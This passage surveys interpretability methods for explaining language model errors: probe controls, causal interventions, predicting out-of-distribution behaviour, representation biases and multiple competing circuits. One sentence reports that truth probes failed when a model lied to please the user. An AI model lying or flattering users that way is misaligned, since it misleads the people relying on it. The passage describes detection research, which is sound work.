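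Attribution estimates influence without changing anything, so Tan and colleagues also ran a causal test. In 60 cases, they masked the most influential input words one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This always worked and took 1.7 words on average. A simpler attribution method needed 3.7 words and sometimes failed, so the main method finds influential words. But the test doesn't require the model to answer correctly afterwards. Masking the word "Japan" might prevent an error about Japan even if that word didn't cause the error.

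### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An account of a model's mechanism is most valuable if it predicts errors that nobody has seen. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues for judging interpretations this way. In its example, a translation system that makes errors about gender might be responding to gender directly or to a person's profession as a stand-in for gender. Both accounts fit the existing findings, so choosing between them requires testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

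In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, so a network's behaviour on them could not show which rule it would follow on new strings. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket.

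| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | valid | valid | yes |
| (() | not valid | not valid | yes |
|)( | valid | not valid | no |

All the networks classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, but they disagreed about strings like the third. Some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few followed neither and called a string valid whenever it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. The smoothness assumption fails for these few networks because they apply one rule to familiar strings and another to new ones.

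Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, distinguished the places where more brackets had closed than opened. Networks with such heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. This held among two-layer networks and among three-layer networks, and none of the one-layer networks had such a head or learned the nesting rule. They found a similar relationship in 79 networks that turned English statements into questions.

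They then ablated the heads' attention patterns. Removing one type of pattern made networks worse at following the nesting rule, as expected, but removing the other, more common type made them better at it. A head can therefore indicate which rule a network follows while making the network worse at following it. Ablation reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). An observer who tests a component only on familiar inputs could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

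This shows that internal evidence can sometimes predict what past behaviour can't. But anyone who thought to test a network on "())(" could have found its rule directly, with much less work. Looking inside helps most when the observer hasn't thought of a question that would separate the possible rules. Researchers could also check the prediction here against hundreds of networks trained on the same task, which nobody can do for a large commercial model.

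In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made predictions about individual answers from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier work had found that models do this by checking separately whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, then combining the results.

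Suppose the new question is whether an item at 7 lira costs between 5 and 9 lira, and the model has seen mostly prices in dollars. To predict whether the model will answer correctly, the researchers find the part of its activations that should represent "above the lower limit". They copy that part into the model's run on a question it is known to answer correctly, such as whether an item at $2 costs between $3 and $6. The correct answer to that question is no, because $2 is too low. If the model represents 7 as above 5, the copied activations should change the answer to yes. The researchers repeat the test with many known questions. The more often the answer changes as it should, the more confident they are that the model will get the new question right.

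They compared this with two simpler methods. One used the probability the model assigned to its own answer as a measure of its confidence. The other was a probe trained to distinguish right from wrong answers on ordinary questions. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) for each method after a change to the questions. For confidence, it shows the best version they tried.

| Change to the questions | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Copying test |
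|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in lira instead of dollars | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names from another language, in the task about who received something | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Different example questions before a factual question | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Distracting text added to MMLU questions | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The copying test did best on eight of the ten changes tested. On prices, the probe's score fell from 0.96 when the currency changed, so it must have relied partly on features that indicated errors only in the original questions. When the names changed, a probe that used the activations involved in the causal mechanism scored 0.81, higher than the ordinary probe. The copying test had only a small advantage on MMLU, which covers many subjects with no common mechanism beyond choosing an option. On unaltered MMLU questions, confidence did slightly better than the copying test.

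Neither of the simpler methods makes full use of the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the copying test with asking the new question ten times in different words and checking how often the answers agree. This would be a fair comparison, because both methods require many runs of the model. Their results show that causal information improves on confidence and ordinary probes when researchers already know how a model does a task. That condition is hard to meet for most of the questions people ask.

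*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests prediction on harder material. Entrants are given an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes in ways that preserve the method of solution. The organisers tried two basic approaches on an 8-billion-parameter model, with guessing at 50%. A probe on the model's activations reached 58.4%, with a spread of 7.5 points across repeated tests. A classifier that used the model's uncertainty as it wrote out its reasoning reached 69.2%, with a spread of 10.1 points. Neither approach uses a known causal mechanism, because nobody has yet identified one for problems this difficult.

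## Checking the evidence from inside the model

Methods for reading a model's internals can find patterns that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested so many places in the salmon's brain that the signal in some of them predicted the photographs' emotional content by chance. Probes, interventions and circuits can mislead in similar ways, and most of these failures have a known check.

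### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe with enough adjustable weights can memorise which label goes with each input, whatever the model has done with that input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. The observer gives each distinct item a random label, keeps that label wherever the item appears, and trains an identical probe on the random labels. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, the items are words and the real labels are parts of speech, so the control task might label "walk" an adjective throughout. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

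selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe separates leap years from ordinary years with 95% accuracy when tested on new wordings about the years it was trained on. If an identical probe, trained on labels assigned to the same years by coin toss, reaches 90%, the selectivity (the gap between the two accuracies) is only 5 points, and memorising could explain most of the first probe's success. If the second probe reaches only 55%, memorising explains little. Testing the first probe on years it wasn't trained on rules out memorising.

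Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks at identifying parts of speech, and more selective. On the harder task of working out which words in a sentence depend on which, the neural networks were more accurate, and limiting their capacity made them more selective with little loss of accuracy. A probe can also be too simple to recover information that the model represents, like the linear probe that couldn't have drawn the grid maps.

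A high control score can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests had suggested the opposite. Each random label depends on the identity of its word, which the model's activations contain, so a method can use the model to learn random labels too.

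A control for a probe has to preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead it to the right answer when copied. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

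Another check is to replace the model with an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that tried to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT. They did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then gave the network random weights, trained new probes on its activations, and repeated this 100 times. At no layer were the probes on the real BERT significantly better than those on the random networks. The words of a review reveal a good deal about its tone, and enough of that information remains after passing through random layers for a probe to use. Doing better than guessing therefore doesn't show that BERT learned to represent tone. The result doesn't show that BERT ignores tone either, and the difference between the real and random networks did grow in later layers.

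### Probes that detect something else

A probe can also succeed by detecting a feature that accompanies the one the observer is looking for. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) used probes to identify the colour of node A in a diagram from a model's activations for small patches of the image. On patches that contained coloured nodes, a probe reached 100% accuracy by detecting the patch's colour, without determining whether the node was A. The researchers added diagrams with no node A, for which the correct answer was "not applicable", so that colour alone was no longer enough.

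For text, the observer can train a classifier on the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did this for collections of true and false statements that other researchers had used to find a "truth direction" in models' activations. In most collections, wording predicted truth little better than guessing. Some classifiers trained on one collection scored well below 50% on another, because the cues had reversed. For example, a classifier that associates "Paris" and "France" with true statements will be wrong about "Paris is not in France". A probe trained on the first collection that is still accurate on the second can't be relying on those cues.

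Testing on material from a new source is therefore more informative than holding back part of the same source. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but did poorly when a model lied to please the user or when the truth differed from what the user expected. A probe trained on all of these together did well on all of them, but that left no unfamiliar type of lie to test it on.

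### What a failed probe shows

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for information about paths a model had rejected. Each prompt described a network of states in which two starting actions, A and B, led along separate branches to different rewards. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model, had to give the letter of the better action. A probe used the model's activations from just before it answered to pick out the state two steps along the rejected branch from six candidates. The prompts came in pairs with different rejected branches, and the probe had to be right about both.

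The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with the 2.8% (1/6 × 1/6) expected from guessing. A classifier that used a few features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. Sion had fixed the method and the criterion for success in advance, so the probe clearly failed.

The first probe failed because it tested for the information in the wrong form, not because the model had no information about the path it rejected. The probe compared the model's activations with a fixed vector for each label, taken out of context. In follow-up tests, the same kind of probe couldn't even identify states on the chosen path that were printed in the prompt. When Sion instead used the activations that the model produced on reading each label in the prompt, success on the original target rose to 69% of pairs in the best version.

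The higher score didn't prove that a representation existed either. Only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each branch, so a decoder that could identify the chosen one could find the other by elimination. A decoder that did this succeeded on 82% of the pairs.

Sion then designed pairs in which the rejected branch split in two, and only one of its two continuations led to a reward. Swapping the continuations left the model's choice, the list of labels and the activations for the two relevant labels unchanged, so the answer could no longer be found by elimination. Sion also required the probe to pass a positive control, which tests whether it can detect information known to be there. The probe had to identify a state on the chosen path with at least 80% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 40% at first, so Sion treated its failure on the rejected path as inconclusive. With more data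 and a different layer, it reached 89%. The probe for the continuation of the chosen path was then right 76% of the time, but the one for the rejected path was right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

This second failure is better evidence than the first because the method had detected similar information elsewhere. It still applies only to one kind of probe at one point in the prompt, and the uncertainty range extends to 56%. In prompts where the swapped lines came before the labels, accuracy was 70%. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks the information.

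### Important features with little activity

A probe can find only what researchers have thought to label. When they don't know what to look for, they often start with the strongest patterns in a network's activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed that these patterns can be a poor guide to what matters.

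They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Five of the inputs mattered, and the other 27 were noise. The network had two outputs:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy output copies one input. The hard output is 1 if the sum of four other inputs is odd and 0 if it is even. After training, the network got both outputs right on input lists that were not in its training data. Each feature determined one output, so the two were equally important to what the network did. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the outputs each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the shares as over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one.

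Two imaginary units show how this is possible. One has an activity of +3 or −3, depending on the easy feature, and the other has an activity of +1 or −1, depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variation. Both features can still be read perfectly, and the next layer can compensate for the difference by giving the second unit three times the weight.

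Learning order explains part of the imbalance. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's share of the variation kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different activations. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is 1, for example, it can check for "either, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the inputs relevant to that feature, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

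The bias isn't universal. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. But where the bias exists, it affects several common methods, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network still got the easy output right every time but performed at chance on the hard one. Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, because they are trained to reconstruct the activations, and strong features contribute most to that. If a network made errors because it computed the hard feature wrongly, an observer who looked at the strongest patterns would see only the easy feature, represented correctly.

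Interventions confirmed that the network used both features. Adding a vector for one feature to the activations reversed that feature's output and left the other unchanged. The hard feature needed a smaller push, as its smaller share of the variation would suggest. (A tenfold difference in variance corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in distance.)

### Computing with encrypted data

The hard feature was weak but still readable. *Representation biases* also discusses homomorphic encryption, an extreme case in which a system computes correctly with data whose form looks unrelated to its content. For example, a cloud service could add up a company's encrypted salaries without being able to read them.

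A simple version comes from a scheme that Marten van Dijk and others published in 2010. The owner of the data picks a secret odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, the owner chooses random whole numbers r and q and calculates

c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt c, the owner divides it by p and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). Here are four encrypted bits with p = 101, a number far too small to be secure:

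| Input | Bit | r | q | Encrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 3 | 7 | 714 |
| X | 1 | 2 | 4 | 409 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 5 | 507 |
| Z | 1 | 4 | 2 | 211 |

A computer that doesn't know p can still calculate the hard feature by adding the encrypted values, which gives 1,841. The owner divides this by 101, gets a remainder of 23, and reads the answer as 1, which is correct because three of the four bits are 1. The owner can similarly find out whether two bits are both 1 from the product of their encrypted values, as long as the remainders stay smaller than p.

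An observer could not tell from the numbers alone that 714 stands for 1 and 507 stands for 0. A linear probe would do no better than guessing, and with numbers as large as real systems use, neither would any practical probe. The computer still holds information about Y, because the result depends on Y, so a failed probe would not show that the information is absent.

An observer who cannot read the encrypted values can still copy them. Replacing the encrypted Y with the encrypted Z makes the sum 1,545 and the remainder 30, so the answer changes to 0, as it should when all four bits are 1. Activation patching can therefore show that a system uses some information even if nobody can decode it. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar pressures may push trained networks towards more readable formats.

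### Several explanations that fit one network

Even an observer who can read and change everything in a network may find several explanations for what it does. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable by the standards researchers normally apply to them.

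Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by removing everything outside it. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

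They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 such matches between them. The circuit search found more explanations in larger networks, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

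These counts overstate the problem for larger tasks. Two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count as two explanations, and the XOR test is easy to pass. There are only 16 functions of two binary inputs, so a circuit that computed one at random would pass one time in 16. But the problem also occurs in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), different reasonable choices of analysis led to circuits that were not interchangeable. This is more serious for studying errors, because circuits that behave differently can predict different mistakes.

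The usual reply is that more varied interventions and tests on new inputs narrow the choice. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and the output switches on if either is active. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, so each looks unnecessary, and a circuit containing just one of them reproduces the output. If the observer switches on each neuron separately when the signal is absent, the output switches on both times, which shows that the network has two working routes. New inputs can also help, because circuits that agree on inputs of zero and one may disagree on an input of 0.6, and the observer can keep those that match the full network.

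The type of intervention matters as much as the size of its effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an experiment in which setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any such question, although the first two results alone made them seem to carry the relevant knowledge.

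Yavuz then studied two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* whose answer was Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made three small models prefer Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that between four and eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. Across all the questions and models, copying the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change it. An intervention can therefore show that certain neurons are enough to produce an error without showing that they are the only ones that could.

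Researchers often estimate the effect of an intervention instead of carrying it out, because testing every component of a large model takes too long. Attribution patching, the common shortcut, measures how the output responds to a tiny change and assumes that a large change has a proportional effect. If the response levels off, the estimate is too high. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) derives a score that flags estimates likely to be wrong, which researchers can then correct or test directly.

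Some claims about mechanisms take few interventions to test. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested claims that a small set of attention heads is enough to carry a model's answer. They copied the heads' outputs from a prompt with a different answer and checked whether the model switched to that answer. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they confirmed 220 of 223 such claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each and allowing at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. In a separate test on smaller models, simply measuring success on a batch of 100 prompts was much less reliable and accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point.

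### What each kind of evidence can correct

Internal evidence can separate systems that behave identically. He and colleagues built a network whose units feed back into one another and a simple chain of units with exactly the same input-output relation at a chosen delay. No number of trials at that delay could tell them apart from outside. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

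If two systems gave the same answer to every possible question, any internal difference between them would matter for a claim about what they represent, but not for predicting their errors. In practice, systems that have agreed so far may differ on the next question. Internal evidence can help show what to ask, as when the neurons behind the 9.11 error suggested a link to Bible verses.

Behaviour, in turn, can show that an internal account is incomplete. An observer who found only the easy feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network could explain one of its outputs but not why the other varied. Interventions might not reveal the omission, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely as possible. Error agreement applies the same idea to wrong answers. Accounts of long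 answers also need to be checked against behaviour, because most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

### When only the outputs are available

Most people who study a commercial model can't see its weights or activations. They can still test whether an error is stable, find which other questions it affects, and rule out any explanation that predicts different answers from the ones the model gives. They can also intervene on the input by changing the prompt.

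If a commercial model says that 2 March 1900 came four days after 27 February, an observer can ask it in a new conversation whether 1900 was a leap year. They can also tell it that 1900 wasn't a leap year and then repeat the original question.

| Answer about the leap year | Answer about the days, with the fact stated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently "no" | three | The model has the information but doesn't use it for the original question |
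| Consistently "yes" | three | The model's information is wrong |
| Varies between attempts | three | The model lacks reliable information |
| Any | four | At least part of the error lies elsewhere, for example in counting |

These explanations are less secure than they would be with a good intervention on activations. The model may answer the direct question by a different route from the one it uses to count days, so a correct "no" doesn't prove that the information was active when the error occurred. Stating the fact may also help for an unrelated reason, such as drawing attention to the end of February, though this is less likely if several different ways of supplying the fact all help. If the interface gives next-token probabilities, the observer can also detect changes too small to alter the answer.

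An observer can also look inside an open model that makes the same error. This can suggest explanations, but models that perform similarly can work differently, even within one family. He and colleagues studied three related models that named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The one with 1.5 billion parameters needed two attention heads to carry the answer, while the smaller and larger models each needed three. A mechanism found in an open model is therefore a hypothesis about the commercial one. The observer can test it by asking the commercial model questions for which the hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer.
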